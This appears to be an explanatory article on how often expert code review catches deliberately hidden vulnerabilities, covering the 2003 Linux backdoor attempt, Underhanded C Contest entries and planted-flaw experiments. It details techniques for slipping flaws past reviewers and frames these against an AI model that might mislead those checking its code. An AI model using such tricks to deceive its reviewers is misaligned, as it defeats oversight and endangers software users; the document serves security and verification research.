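# How often expert code review catches deliberately hidden vulnerabilities

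## What is a deliberately hidden vulnerability, and what is code review meant to catch?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can exploit to make it do something its owner does not want. Most known vulnerabilities began as mistakes, such as misjudging how much text a field could hold or forgetting to check a permission. A smaller number were put in on purpose by people who wrote the surrounding code so that other programmers would overlook the flaw. People have done this in contests, in experiments and in real attacks on widely used software.

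The usual defence is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. Programmers adopted it mainly to catch one another's mistakes and keep code understandable. It may or may not also stop people who set out to defeat it.

### How a change reaches users

Most teams keep their source code in a version control system such as Git, which stores every past version of each file along with who changed it and when. To change the code, a programmer edits a private copy and sends the project a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove with a short message about its purpose. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, reads the patch or asks a colleague to, and often discusses it with the programmer. Once the maintainer accepts it, the patch becomes a commit, a change recorded in the project's history, and everyone who copies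 the code from then on gets it. Projects periodically package the current code as a release. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often publish it as a release tarball, a packaged archive that can differ from the public repository. Distributors such as Debian then build the release into the operating systems that people install.

Software also checks the change. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, called continuous integration, in which a server compiles the program after each commit, reruns its tests, and typically blocks a change that fails. Some projects add fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program many randomly altered inputs, usually for about ten minutes, and watches for crashes. These checks find failures, but a secret password written into a login routine causes none, and Kokkonis and colleagues report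 that existing pipelines cannot detect it.

So the job falls to the human reader. Reviewers ask whether the patch does what its message promises, handles unusual inputs, fits the design, and will be clear to the next person who reads it. They read some patches more carefully than others. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decisions about its kernel (the core of the operating system), described his own reviewing in a mailing-list thread, McVoy's *BK2CVS problem* (2003). He said that how closely he checked an emailed patch depended on who had sent it, but that he would always read a change to a core file and expect an explanation for it.

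Code review assumes that contributors act in good faith. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* state that kernel developers have agreed to receive good-faith contributions but have not consented to receiving patches with deliberate flaws. The assumption of good faith affects how reviewers read code. A reviewer hunting for mistakes looks for places where the code departs from what its author intended, and learns that intention from the author's message, comments and variable names, all of which a dishonest author controls. Wheeler, a software security researcher who has studied misleading code, quotes an experienced reviewer who admitted that he finds it easier to skip over code with a good comment above it.

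### Honest flaws, concealed flaws and backdoors

An honest flaw is a vulnerability that its author put in by mistake. A concealed flaw is one that its author put in on purpose and tried to hide from reviewers. A backdoor is a concealed flaw that gives its author, or someone the author chooses, secret access. A concealed flaw can do harm without being a backdoor, for example by making a voting program miscount votes.

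Kokkonis and colleagues describe a simple backdoor from a real attack. Between 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed vsFTPd, a program for transferring files, and replaced the official release with their own version. Anyone who then typed a smiley as the username got full remote control of the machine. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide every backdoor into four parts, all present in the vsFTPd case: an input source (the username field), a trigger (the smiley), a payload (the code that opens a command line for the attacker) and a privileged state (the attacker's full control of the machine).

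They then ask how an analyst could tell that a vulnerability was deliberate. If the program contains an explicit path from trigger to payload, as with a smiley or a built-in password, the analyst can tell from the code, since nobody writes such a path by accident. But the way in may instead be a bug, such as a field that accepts more text than its memory can hold, which lets an attacker overwrite whatever is next to it. Thomas and Francillon conclude that an analyst cannot tell on technical grounds alone whether such a bug is deliberate. Any evidence of intent is outside the code, in the version history or in the lack of a good reason for the change.

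All eleven real-world backdoors in the comparison were of the explicit kind. Real attackers may mostly use crude methods, or their subtler backdoors may be recorded in bug databases as ordinary errors. A sample of detected backdoors is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A hidden flaw has plausible deniability if it looks like an ordinary mistake once someone finds it. People who hide flaws value this highly. In *The 2009 challenge* (2009), the Underhanded C Contest, a contest in misleading programming, gave extra credit for bad behaviour that was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake". Security writers sometimes call a plausibly deniable backdoor a "bugdoor", which *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) defines as a backdoor that someone could plausibly argue was a genuine bug.

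Deniability makes deliberate vulnerabilities hard to count as well as hard to blame on anyone. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a security report from the code-hosting company GitHub, examined a random sample of 521 security advisories and found that 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour such as backdoor attempts. The other 83% would include any good backdoors, because the report describes a good backdoor as one that nobody can tell from a normal programming mistake. A reviewer can also catch such a bug without learning that it was an attack, and the contributor can apologise, fix it and try again.

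### Underhanded is not obfuscated

Underhanded code looks clear and innocent but does something harmful. The organisers of the Underhanded C Contest, which ran on and off from 2005 to 2015, ask for programs as "readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" that nonetheless misbehave. (C is the programming language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software.)

Obfuscated code is visibly hard to read. Entrants in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest try to write the most obscure program the rules allow, according to IOCCC's *About the International Obfuscated C Code Contest*. That contest is easy to confuse with the Underhanded C Contest, since both involve tricky C written for sport. But the founders of the underhanded contest announced it as in many ways the exact opposite of the obfuscated one, in a passage reproduced in Shostack (2005), *2005 Underhanded C Contest*.

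*Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, excludes obfuscated code. Wheeler reasons that reviewers can see at once that they cannot follow such code, which is enough reason to distrust it. A project can therefore reject unreadable patches without working out what they do. Reviewers have no such reason to reject underhanded code, because they come away believing they have understood it.

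### The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel

A good short example of a deliberately hidden vulnerability is a two-line change to the Linux kernel's code in 2003. The kernel's developers then kept their master copy in a version control system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, ran a second copy on an older system, CVS. Changes were exported automatically from BitKeeper to CVS, but not back. In early November somebody, apparently after breaking into the server, wrote the two lines directly into the CVS copy. The change was logged under the name of David Miller, a trusted kernel developer, who denied any part in it.

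The change touched wait4, a function that lets a program pause until another program has finished. The added lines looked like a routine check that returned an error if a program run by user 0 called wait4 with a certain odd pair of options. User 0 is root, the account that may do anything on the machine.

In C, two equals signs compare and a single one assigns. To test whether the user is root, a programmer writes `uid == 0`. The intruder wrote `uid = 0`, which makes the user root. C evaluates the second half of the condition only if the first half is true, so nothing happens until a program passes the odd pair of options. The assignment then runs and gives the program root's powers. The assignment's value is zero, which C treats as false, so the condition as a whole fails and the program continues without an error. *The upcoming security fight*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, pointed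 out that an attacker would already have needed a way to run programs on the machine, contrary to reports of a remote hole.

An automated check found this change, not someone reading the code. BitMover ran a nightly job that compared the public CVS copy with its own, and the job flagged a mismatch in one file. Larry McVoy, the company's founder, saw that the newest entries lacked the pointer that tied every legitimate CVS change to its BitKeeper original. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), a retelling on a technology policy blog, likewise explains that the change had no record of approval. McVoy restored the file and told the kernel mailing list that the problem was only an annoyance for CVS users.

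Then a subscriber asked, out of curiosity, what the changed lines were, and McVoy posted them. Ten minutes later one developer wrote that they looked odd. Fifteen minutes after that another, Chad Kitching, asked whether this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy praised the catch and said he had missed it.

People rightly cite this as a success for open code, but it is weak evidence about review. The readers who caught the trick had two lines in front of them and already knew that an intruder had put them there. A reviewer would have seen the same lines under a trusted colleague's name, possibly in the middle of a long patch. McVoy, an expert with every reason to be suspicious, looked at the lines and saw nothing wrong. Freedom to Tinker similarly judges, though nobody tested this, that an expert reading casually would have passed the lines as harmless and that only a really careful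 reader would have noticed the missing equals sign.

Kitching noticed that the line after the supposed check overwrote its error code, so the check would have done nothing even with the right operator. A maintainer who insisted on knowing what the check was for would probably have stopped the patch even without spotting the trick. However, another subscriber pointed out that the parentheses around the assignment kept the compiler from issuing its usual warning.

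If someone had caught the lines in ordinary review, the intruder could have passed them off as an accident, because confusing the two operators is an old and common mistake. Poulsen (2003), in *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks*, quotes the security consultant Ryan Russell, who called the flaw indistinguishable from an accidental bug. The server break-in showed that the lines were deliberate.

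Accounts differ on whether the 2003 backdoor could have reached the official kernel. Poulsen wrote that without the integrity check it could have, if a developer had built on the altered CVS file and sent the result to Torvalds. Torvalds and LWN both said there was no route. They seem to be right, because a patch lists only differences from the copy its author started with, so lines already in that copy would not normally be included. The kernel developer Theodore Ts'o raised one other possibility, that a distributor might have built its product from the CVS copy. He worried more about a subtle patch that claimed to fix a bug but opened a security hole, sent to Torvalds under a forged name among plausible changes. Unlike the 2003 backdoor, that patch would have gone through review.

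### The question

The catch rate is the number of deliberately hidden flaws that skilled reviewers stopped, divided by the number submitted. Real attacks rarely provide enough information to calculate it, because some, like the one in 2003, bypass review, and hidden flaws that nobody finds can't be counted. Better evidence comes from settings where someone knows which flaws were submitted, such as contests whose entrants explain their tricks afterwards and tests with planted flaws. The University of Minnesota's patches to Linux and the backdoor in the xz utils compression software are also relevant, though people often misdescribe both.

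How often reviewers catch deliberately hidden vulnerabilities matters beyond the security of open-source projects because AI models also write code, and a capable model might try to mislead the people who check its work. AI safety researchers call the party that produces a piece of work the generator and the party that judges whether it is good the verifier. A patch's author and its reviewer fill these roles, so the record of human code review bears on the dispute over whether checking is easier than writing.

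## What do the underhanded-code contests show?

The earliest underhanded-code contest that Wheeler found took place in 2004, and he entered it. The organiser, Daniel Horn, wanted a program that appeared to count votes properly but favoured one candidate. His announcement, *The Obfuscated V contest*, also allowed a subtler version that miscounted only on November 2, the day of that year's US presidential election. Despite the contest's name, Horn graded entries partly on how believable the code was.

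Horn's contest inspired Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, to start the Underhanded C Contest, which he ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. In each round, entrants had to write a program that did an ordinary job while hiding a specified harmful behavior. The prize was at first a case of beer. By 2015 it was $1,000 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons and that helped design that year's task.

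These are the winners of seven rounds:

| Round | Job | Hidden harm | Winning trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (tie) | Process an image | Mark it with a secret fingerprint | Natori Shin: an array that the program fills only partly. M Joonas Pihlaja and Paul V-Khuong: machine code disguised as a list of numbers |
| 2007 | Encrypt a file | Encrypt a few files weakly | Emmanuel Colbus: a wrong declaration of the clock function, which sometimes makes the program print the key |
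| 2008 | Black out parts of an image | Leave those parts recoverable | John Meacham: zeros that keep the length of the original numbers |
| 2009 | Route airline luggage | Misroute a bag when a clerk types a certain comment | Sam Blackburn: a missing comma in a list of swear words |
| 2013 | Measure how closely two users of a social network are linked | Give the author access to strangers' accounts | Alex Olson: two files that disagree on the size of a result |
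| 2014 | Copy the posts of users under surveillance | Tip those users off | Karen Pease: a clock check that corrupts the audit log |
| 2015 | Compare a warhead's radiation with a reference | Pass a fake warhead | Linus Åkesson: two files that disagree on the size of a number |

Other programmers copied the format. Wheeler lists a JavaScript Misdirection Contest in 2015, with 34 valid entries, and an Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018 and dealt with encryption software. The first Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest took place in 2017, for the language used to write "smart contracts", programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. An Underhanded Rust Contest opened in December 2016, extended its deadline and never published an entry. Rust's designers built it to rule out many of C's memory errors, but the lack of published entries is weak evidence that nobody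 could write underhanded Rust.

### The scoring rules

Craver's scoring in effect rewarded the kind of code that reviewers are likely to approve. Besides the credit for a flaw that could pass as a beginner's mistake, the 2009 rules gave more points to code that still looked innocent under syntax colouring, the feature of most programmers' editors that shows comments, keywords and quoted text in different colours. Code disguised as a comment would appear in the wrong colour, so a flaw has to be better hidden to earn those points.

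Short programs scored higher in the Underhanded C Contest. The contest's *The 2005 challenge* page says that small programs are inherently more trustworthy because a large one has more room to hide things. The 2007 rules, quoted in *Weak Crypto Contest*, warned that a file of more than 200 lines was unlikely to win, adding, "You can hide a semi truck in 300 lines of C."

By 2015 the rules were more exact. According to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016), a trick on the reader's eyesight, such as a letter l in place of the digit 1, scored as highly as a deep technical trick. Entries scored more for flaws that an attacker could easily trigger but ordinary users would rarely trigger by accident, and for humour or spite, such as putting the error in the error-checking code. Entrants had to send their explanations in a separate "spoiler" file so that the judges could first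 read each program without knowing how it worked.

### The 2008 winner: a redaction that keeps the brightness

The Underhanded C Contest's 2008 task, described on its *This year's challenge* page, was to write a program that blanks out rectangles in an image, as an office might do to names in a scanned document, but leaves the blanked parts recoverable. A faint trace of the original was enough, because an attacker may already know that a block covers one of two words and need only a hint about which one.

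Many entries either scrambled the pixels with a random-looking mask that an attacker could recreate, or let the original data spill over the end of the file, where image viewers ignore it. A reviewer could ask why the first kind of program scrambles pixels it is meant to delete, or why the second kind makes the file larger. Meacham's 55-line program used neither approach.

Meacham used a version of the PPM image format that stores a picture as plain text. Each pixel is three decimal numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. His program copies the file one character at a time. Outside the rectangle it copies every character unchanged. Inside, it writes a 0 in place of each digit and leaves the spaces alone. Three sample values show the result:

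| Original value | Text in the redacted file | Appearance on screen | What the text reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | black | the value was between 0 and 9 |
| 64 | 00 | black | the value was between 10 and 99 |
| 231 | 000 | black | the value was 100 or more |

An image viewer treats 0, 00 and 000 as the same number, so the rectangle is solid black. But anyone who opens the file as text can count the digits. On a scan of black print on white paper, where ink is close to 0 and paper close to 255, the digit counts are enough to make the words legible.

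A careful reader of Meacham's code would confirm that the program finds the right rectangle and sets every value inside it to zero. To catch the flaw, the reader also has to remember that the program edits numbers as text, and that zero can be written as 0, 00 or 000. Most programmers have no reason to think about this, because in the more common binary image formats a zero takes up as much room as any other value, and overwriting with zeros is the correct method. The output looks reassuring too. Craver (2009) remarked in *2008 Winners* that the program zeroed the pixels without changing the file size. In this format the unchanged size is a sign of the leak, since a correct redaction would write a single 0 for each value and the file would shrink.

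Meacham also had a reasonable technical objection ready for any reviewer who suggested a safer design. In a comment under the announcement, he said he processed the input character by character to get around a problem with fgets, a standard C function for reading text, and that a version without the leak would have been "more complicated or buggy".

### The 2015 winner: a warhead test that misreads its data

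In the 2015 task, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and each wants to check that the other is destroying real ones. A warhead's gamma rays identify its material, but sharing the full scan would reveal design secrets, so a program compares the scan with a reference and outputs only yes or no. Entrants had to write the comparison so that the country being inspected could get a yes for a fake.

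Åkesson's entry is 66 lines long and follows a published method for comparing spectra. A scan is a list of counts, one for each band of energy. The program adds up the counts and rejects the warhead if the total is too low. It then smooths both scans, picks out their peaks and scores how similar the two shapes are. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match.

The code is in three files. The header match.h holds the declarations that the other two are meant to share, including a type named `float_t`, defined as an 8-byte number. The main file, match.c, includes this header, but spectral_contrast.c, which computes the score, includes only math.h, the header of C's standard mathematics library. A comment explains that the file needs the square root function. However, math.h also defines `float_t`, and on most machines it does so as a 4-byte number. A C compiler handles each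 file separately, so it never compares the two definitions.

The main file therefore passes a list of 8-byte numbers, but the scoring file reads it as a list of 4-byte numbers. With 1,000 bands, it reads 1,000 4-byte numbers, which cover only the first half of the data, so the upper half of the energy range never affects the score.

The scoring file also misreads each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers. As Åkesson explains, the counts are whole numbers below about a million, so the second half of each 8-byte number contains only zeros, which are the same in both scans and don't affect the score. The first half becomes a number that grows roughly as the eighth root of the true value. A count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The score still depends on where the peaks are but hardly on how large they are.

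To cheat, the country puts a small part of the required plutonium into the fake, along with another radioactive material whose peaks are in the upper half of the range. The extra material brings the total up to the required level without affecting the score. Åkesson tried this on 1,000 simulated materials, mixing 10% of the real one with 90% of a filler. Many of these crude mixtures failed, but the country needs only one that passes, and one of his examples passed at thresholds up to 0.72.

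Åkesson's documentation, which had recommended a threshold of 0.6, is itself good misdirection. In it he warns that a country might present a warhead with only a small fraction of the material, which is the attack he had prepared, and offers the check on the total as the remedy. He also reports a test in which the program distinguished matching materials from different ones. A reviewer who reran such a test would get good results, because the program works well enough on honest inputs.

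Someone reading the code line by line finds a standard method, sensible names and no incorrect line. The mistake is that the scoring file doesn't include match.h. To notice this, a reader has to ask where the scoring file gets its definition of `float_t`, having just read one in match.h that seems to apply. Craver wrote that a reader who misses this confusion will find nothing else in the program even slightly suspicious. Forgetting a header is also a common mistake, so the programmer could easily claim it was an accident.

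### The kinds of trick

Many entries rely on features of the programming language that make code do something other than what it appears to do. Blackburn's luggage program used a list of word pairs to replace swear words in the clerks' comments with milder versions. The list was missing a comma, so C silently joined two neighbouring pieces of quoted text into one. A comment containing "damn" then grew too long for its space and overwrote the marker beside it, which deleted the record. In 2005 Natori Shin blurred an image using a square table of weights but filled in only a circle in the middle of it. The corners kept whatever was left in memory, which was details of the image file, such as its owner and creation date.

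The winning entries of 2007, 2013 and 2015 all depend on two declarations that disagree. Olson's 2013 program measured the distance between two users in friendship links, which determined how much of each other's accounts they could see. One file declared the result of a validity check as a smaller type than the other file used to write it, so the extra bytes overwrote the neighbouring value, which was the distance. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* page, anyone who opened an account named "!!!" got maximum access to everyone else's. A flaw like this is hard to catch by reading one file at a time, and a patch shows even less of the program.

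Misleading comments take less work to write. Contestants in the JavaScript contest put a link to Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site for programmers, above the strange lines, since honest programmers often explain unusual code that way. In a 2014 entry to the C contest, the comment "Ticket 1885: make sure all structs are neatly packed" justified the compiler instruction that caused the corruption. One Python example uses two slashes, which begin a comment in many languages but mean division in Python, so a reader who knows several languages mistakes live code for a comment. Wheeler opened it in an editor with syntax colouring and still did not notice the difference in colour.

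Several entries put the flaw inside a safety check. A 2009 runner-up, RHays, wrote a text-comparison function named `safe_strcmp` and included three tests showing that it handled missing text properly. Inside the function, he compared a character with the digit 0 instead of the special zero character that marks the end of a piece of text. As a result, any luggage record whose comment began with a 0 vanished from the results. The Underhanded C Contest judges admired the needlessly long comparison because its pattern fooled the eye and it was "just amateurish enough" to pass as a student's error. A 2015 entrant, Michael Dunphy, checked for invalid numbers but recorded any error in a copy of a variable, so the error never reached the rest of the program. In 2013 Gaëtan Leurent added a check that the compiler was entitled to remove, because under C's rules the error could not occur. A reviewer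 reading Leurent's source code would have relied on a protection that was missing from the running program.

The rules gave extra points for hiding flaws in safety checks, so the entries don't show that attackers favour this method. They do suggest that it works because readers who see a check for bad input tend to assume the author was careful and may not verify that the check does anything.

The Underhanded Crypto Contest produced more specialised flaws. Its 2015 round had only five entries, three of them patches to GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The Underhanded Crypto Contest results describe how the winning patch, by Joseph Birr-Pixton, weakened DSA digital signatures. Each DSA signature needs a fresh random number, and anyone who works out that number can recover the signer's private key. GnuPG drew a random number and, if it was too large, redrew only the top 32 bits. Birr-Pixton's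 patch erased the number from memory, on the grounds that it had to stay secret. Going by the steps the organisers list, a redrawn number would then be 32 random bits followed by zeros, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility.

Erasing secrets from memory is normally good practice, so a reviewer without the right background would probably approve the patch. It doesn't resemble a typical programming error. Wheeler found that many of the crypto contest's winners likewise used highly technical weaknesses, while entries in other contests often used mistakes that programmers already make. He concluded that software in fields like cryptography needs in-depth review by specialists.

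The two kinds of trick call for different defences. Any competent C programmer can recognise a missing comma or a single equals sign, so careful reading may be enough to catch such errors, and tools can search for them. In the Solidity contest, for example, many entrants gave their own variables the names of built-in ones, such as the one for the current time. The language's developers had begun adding warnings about this shortly before the contest, and they used the results to improve their tools. But reading the GnuPG patch more carefully does not help a reviewer who does not know how DSA fails.

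Spotting the two definitions in Åkesson's program takes ordinary knowledge of C, but working out how to use them to get a fake warhead past the program takes knowledge of how computers store fractions. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) invites readers to look for the flaw and then, "less likely", for the way to exploit it. A reviewer who finds the flaw can stop the attack without knowing how to exploit it, but would probably report a forgotten header and not suspect the author.

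Contestants often arrived at the same trick independently. About a third of the 2015 entries used NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer gives for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects a warhead when its score is below a threshold will accept one whose score is undefined. According to the Underhanded C Contest's 2007 *This year's challenge* page, David Wagner and Philipe Biondi separately submitted the same faulty version of a known cipher that year. This fits Wheeler's view that many samples exploit a fairly small number of weaknesses. He went on to measure how well simple countermeasures work against them.

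The popular tricks were also easier to spot. Most of the NaN entries missed the shortlist, some because they divided without first checking for zero. Craver compared seeing this as a C programmer to "watching a toddler playing with a steak knife".

### Why the contests give no catch rate

The contests show that a skilled programmer can write short, readable code with a serious flaw that another skilled programmer may miss. They don't provide even a rough estimate of how often reviewers would catch such flaws.

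The judges' remarks are the closest thing to a measurement, since the judges could read each program before its explanation. In 2008 there were over 100 entries, and Craver wrote that working out what they all did "wasn't easy". In 2013 there were over 40, and the judges found them a lot of work, especially because some entrants gave no hints about their bugs. The comments on one runner-up that year, by Simon Nicolussi, include "This one still has me confused", although a correct explanation follows. In *2014 Winners*, Craver (2015) says he stared at a very short and readable entry by Domenico Andriole without finding the bug. The bug was in the notes at the top of the file, which mentioned that the program downloads each watched user's profile picture. A user who kept the picture on a server they could monitor would see the request and know that someone was watching.

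So an expert who knew that a program was malicious, and roughly what harm to look for, could still miss the trick. But these are anecdotes about memorable entries. Craver never published how many flaws the judges found before opening the spoiler files, or how long they spent looking.

Wheeler offers a firmer example from Horn's vote-counting contest. Horn had published a one-line explanation of each program, and when Wheeler compared 41 of the explanations with the code, he found four that were wrong, misleading or did not match any attack in the file. He concludes that malicious code can be hard to pin down even for someone who knows it is malicious and has a hint. The strongest of the four cases is the program by Ryan Cumings. Horn thought its trick was a letter O in place of a zero, which the program does contain, but the votes were actually miscounted because of a misused arithmetic operator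 some twenty lines further on. Horn seems to have found one oddity and stopped looking, as any reviewer might. The other three cases are weaker evidence. One explanation was merely badly worded, another entry's attack depended on a command that Horn had not kept, and the published code for the third contained no attack at all, which might be a filing error.

Several features of the contests make their flaws look harder to catch than hidden flaws would be in general. The published entries are mostly winners and runners-up, and as of 2020, Wheeler had asked for the complete set of C entries but not received it. The judges found even some of the published entries suspicious on sight. They wrote that nobody could conceal the strange line in Daniel Hartmeier's 2013 entry and that it was obviously intentional. Craver also found a 2015 runner-up suspicious because it copied its data into an elaborate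 structure for a job that needed only a simple loop. Entrants could also design the whole program around the flaw, as Åkesson did when he chose smoothing steps that would keep his values as whole numbers, whereas someone who sends a patch to an existing project has to work with other people's code.

Other features of the contests made flaws easier to catch than they are in practice. Unlike a maintainer reading a routine patch, Craver's judges knew that every program contained a flaw. They read programs of 50 to 100 lines, whereas real projects can run to millions, and by Craver's own reasoning more code means more places to hide things. They could also be suspicious of everything, because no entry was honest. A reviewer who treated every patch that way would reject a lot of good work, and the contests included no honest programs from which to estimate how much.

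The contests cannot show which set of biases is larger. An estimate would require a count of the flaws missed by reviewers who do not know whether any are present. Experiments with planted flaws are meant to provide that count.

Contest entrants had about three months and competed for a case of beer, a gift certificate or at most $1,000, yet some of them wrote code whose trick Craver could not spot without help. An attacker with a salary, several colleagues and a year to prepare could presumably do at least as well.

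## How often do reviewers find a planted flaw in controlled tests?

An experimenter can plant a flaw, give the code to several reviewers and count how many report it. This measures the share of reviewers who find a known flaw, which the contests could not do. Only a few of these tests use flaws that somebody tried hard to hide. Others use everyday programming mistakes to measure how much reviewers notice when they expect no trouble and how much more they notice after a warning.

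### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a 460-line program for voting machines, as part of his doctoral research and designed it so that outsiders could check it. He and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had expert reviewers examine the program, and for part of the review they deliberately inserted a bug. *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, reproduces Wagner's description of the test and his invitation to readers to try it.

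Yee and Wagner told the reviewers that at least one bug lay in a marked region of about 100 lines. They supplied a document that argued in detail why the original program was secure, and they answered questions while the reviewers worked. To imitate an insider attack, they told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to tell the truth about anything the reviewers could check mechanically or from an independent source, such as how Python works or what the code does when it runs. They made no such promise about why a line was there, so the reviewers could not rely on the author's explanation of the code, as ordinary reviewers heavily do.

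The bug had to go undetected in the test that election officials run before a vote. Officials typically cast at least one ballot for each candidate and check the machine's count, so a program that ignored one candidate's votes would fail. The reviewers therefore had to find the bug by reading the code.

Unlike the contest entrants, Yee and Wagner added their flaw to code that Yee had already written to be easy to verify, which is closer to what an attacker who sends a patch has to do. Readers who take up Wagner's invitation cannot compare the altered file with the original, as a maintainer reviewing a patch does from the start. Wagner left the original out of the material he posted because the comparison would reveal the change at once.

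Wagner's post does not report how many of the reviewers found the bug. It is useful here as a reference point because reviewers in the other tests had less precise warnings, and many had none.

### Hack-a-Vote

A graduate course in computer security at Rice University produced a fuller set of results. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price, Rudys and colleagues (2004) describe how they wrote a simplified voting machine in about 2,000 lines of Java and asked students to rig it. Working in pairs, the students had two weeks to act as corrupt developers and hide one or more flaws in the code. Each pair then had one week to find the flaws in two systems that other pairs had rigged. The students could not compare the code directly with the original, though they had all worked on it and could remember much of it.

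Some hacks were crude. One pair added votes for a chosen party, but only on machines numbered three or higher, expecting testers to set up no more than two. This hid the fraud from people running the program, but it was still visible in the code. Other hacks were designed to mislead people reading the code. In one system, a call appeared to save the votes through a class (a unit of Java code) named `BallotControl`, but it went to a variable with the same name, which led to different code. In another, the function that should have shuffled the ballots to protect voters' privacy did nothing.

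The subtlest hack changed how the program decides whether two candidates are the same person. The vote counter kept a table with one entry per candidate, and the students rewrote the matching rule so that two candidates matched if one's name began with the other's. Candidates named Ann and Anna would then share an entry, so one would receive both candidates' votes and the other would disappear from the results. Java programmers routinely write the altered functions themselves, and most forms of testing would not reveal the problem.

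Two pairs of students examined each system. All but one of the hacks were found by at least one pair, and about two in three were found by both. The one they missed was a command-line option that cut a voting terminal off from the officials' console.

Bannet and colleagues describe about fifteen hacks but do not report the total. If there were fifteen, both pairs of students found ten, only one pair found four, and neither found the last. Two pairs looked for each hack, so the students succeeded in about 24 of 30 attempts, or 80%. Two auditing teams that each find 80% of flaws independently would both miss about 4% of them. That is close to the observed one in fifteen, so these results give no sign that the pairs tended to miss the same hacks. But the sample is too small to reveal a moderate tendency.

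The 80% rate is much higher than the contests might suggest, and several features of the exercise raised it. The students knew that every system contained a hack. They also knew the original program, so they could look for whatever seemed new. The code was short, clean and well commented, and the rules did not let the attackers rewrite large parts of it. However, the auditors were students with other courses, and Bannet and colleagues acknowledge that a week of part-time work is an imperfect stand-in for a professional audit.

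The program in the Rice exercise had 2,000 lines of code, compared with more than 50,000 in a real voting machine made by Diebold. An employee of the company that had reviewed the Diebold code reportedly said that a hack in it would have a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. That is one person's guess, but nobody has repeated the Rice exercise on a program of that size to test it.

The students also sometimes found a hack without understanding it. Some noticed the altered matching rule but did not work out that it could remove a candidate from the count. A bug in the hack may have made it harder to analyse. In an ordinary project, noticing the change would probably still be enough to stop the patch.

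### Reviewers who expect nothing

Most reviewers have no reason to think that the change they are reviewing contains a vulnerability. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested 146 volunteers in that position, recruited through programmers' forums, social media and personal contacts. Of these, 105 reported at least three years of professional programming. The volunteers saw a web page that closely resembled a widely used review tool, and the instructions said only that the researchers wanted to improve code review.

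The change was about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The researchers planted one of two flaws in it and assigned the versions at random:

- In one version, the program built a database query by pasting in the employee ID exactly as the user supplied it. Someone who enters a fragment of database code instead of an ID can change what the query does. Security textbooks call this SQL injection, and it is among their most familiar examples.
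- In the other, the program calculated the price of extra vacation days without checking that the number of days was positive. An employee who asked to buy minus five days would be owed money.

Both flaws come from trusting user input, and the page showed all the code needed to find either one. Yet 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check on the number of days. These counts are from the paper's results table; its text gives a lower percentage for the missing check.

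Volunteers recruited online might not try hard, so the researchers also added an ordinary bug to both versions. It was an error in handling an unusual case, the kind reviewers commonly look for. About half the participants (76) found it. They were not significantly more or less likely than the others to find the vulnerability, so lack of effort does not seem to explain the misses. The result also suggests that a single reviewer misses many ordinary bugs.

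Reviewers who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was a common problem, that it was easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who caught the missing check had to imagine what a dishonest employee might type, and they said that they habitually examined whatever a user can enter. Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers do much better when a well-known attack is visible in the code.

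Someone hiding a flaw has good reason to avoid patterns that reviewers recognise. Of the two planted flaws, the missing check is therefore the better model of a hidden one, although nobody tried to hide it. A missing check is also easy to pass off as a mistake, because honest programmers often forget such checks.

### What a warning adds

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the study was about security, asked about their training and habits, and revealed that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. They then invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had overlooked the missing check. In all, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found the flaw in their version, even after learning that the change, about 140 lines long, contained one.

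Some of the people who still missed the unchecked number blamed inattention, and others said they had been looking at different aspects of the code. Eight had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, a mistake like the one Horn seems to have made in his vote-counting contest. This suggests that an attacker could leave a harmless mistake as a decoy, though the experiment did not test that and found no statistical link between noticing the bug and missing the flaw.

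This design cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a second look, because anyone who reads the same code twice may notice something new. To isolate the warning's effect, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a second experiment in *Less is More*. They randomly assigned 150 participants to receive either a security instruction or no such instruction before the review, and each person reviewed the code once.

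The change this time was 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website, and every participant's version had the same two flaws. If the database failed, the program wrote the whole failed query, including the user's email address and password data, to a log file, where anyone with access could read it. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that runs so fast that an attacker can guess passwords by trying huge numbers of them. Neither flaw was hidden, and the name MD5 appeared in quotation marks near the top of the code.

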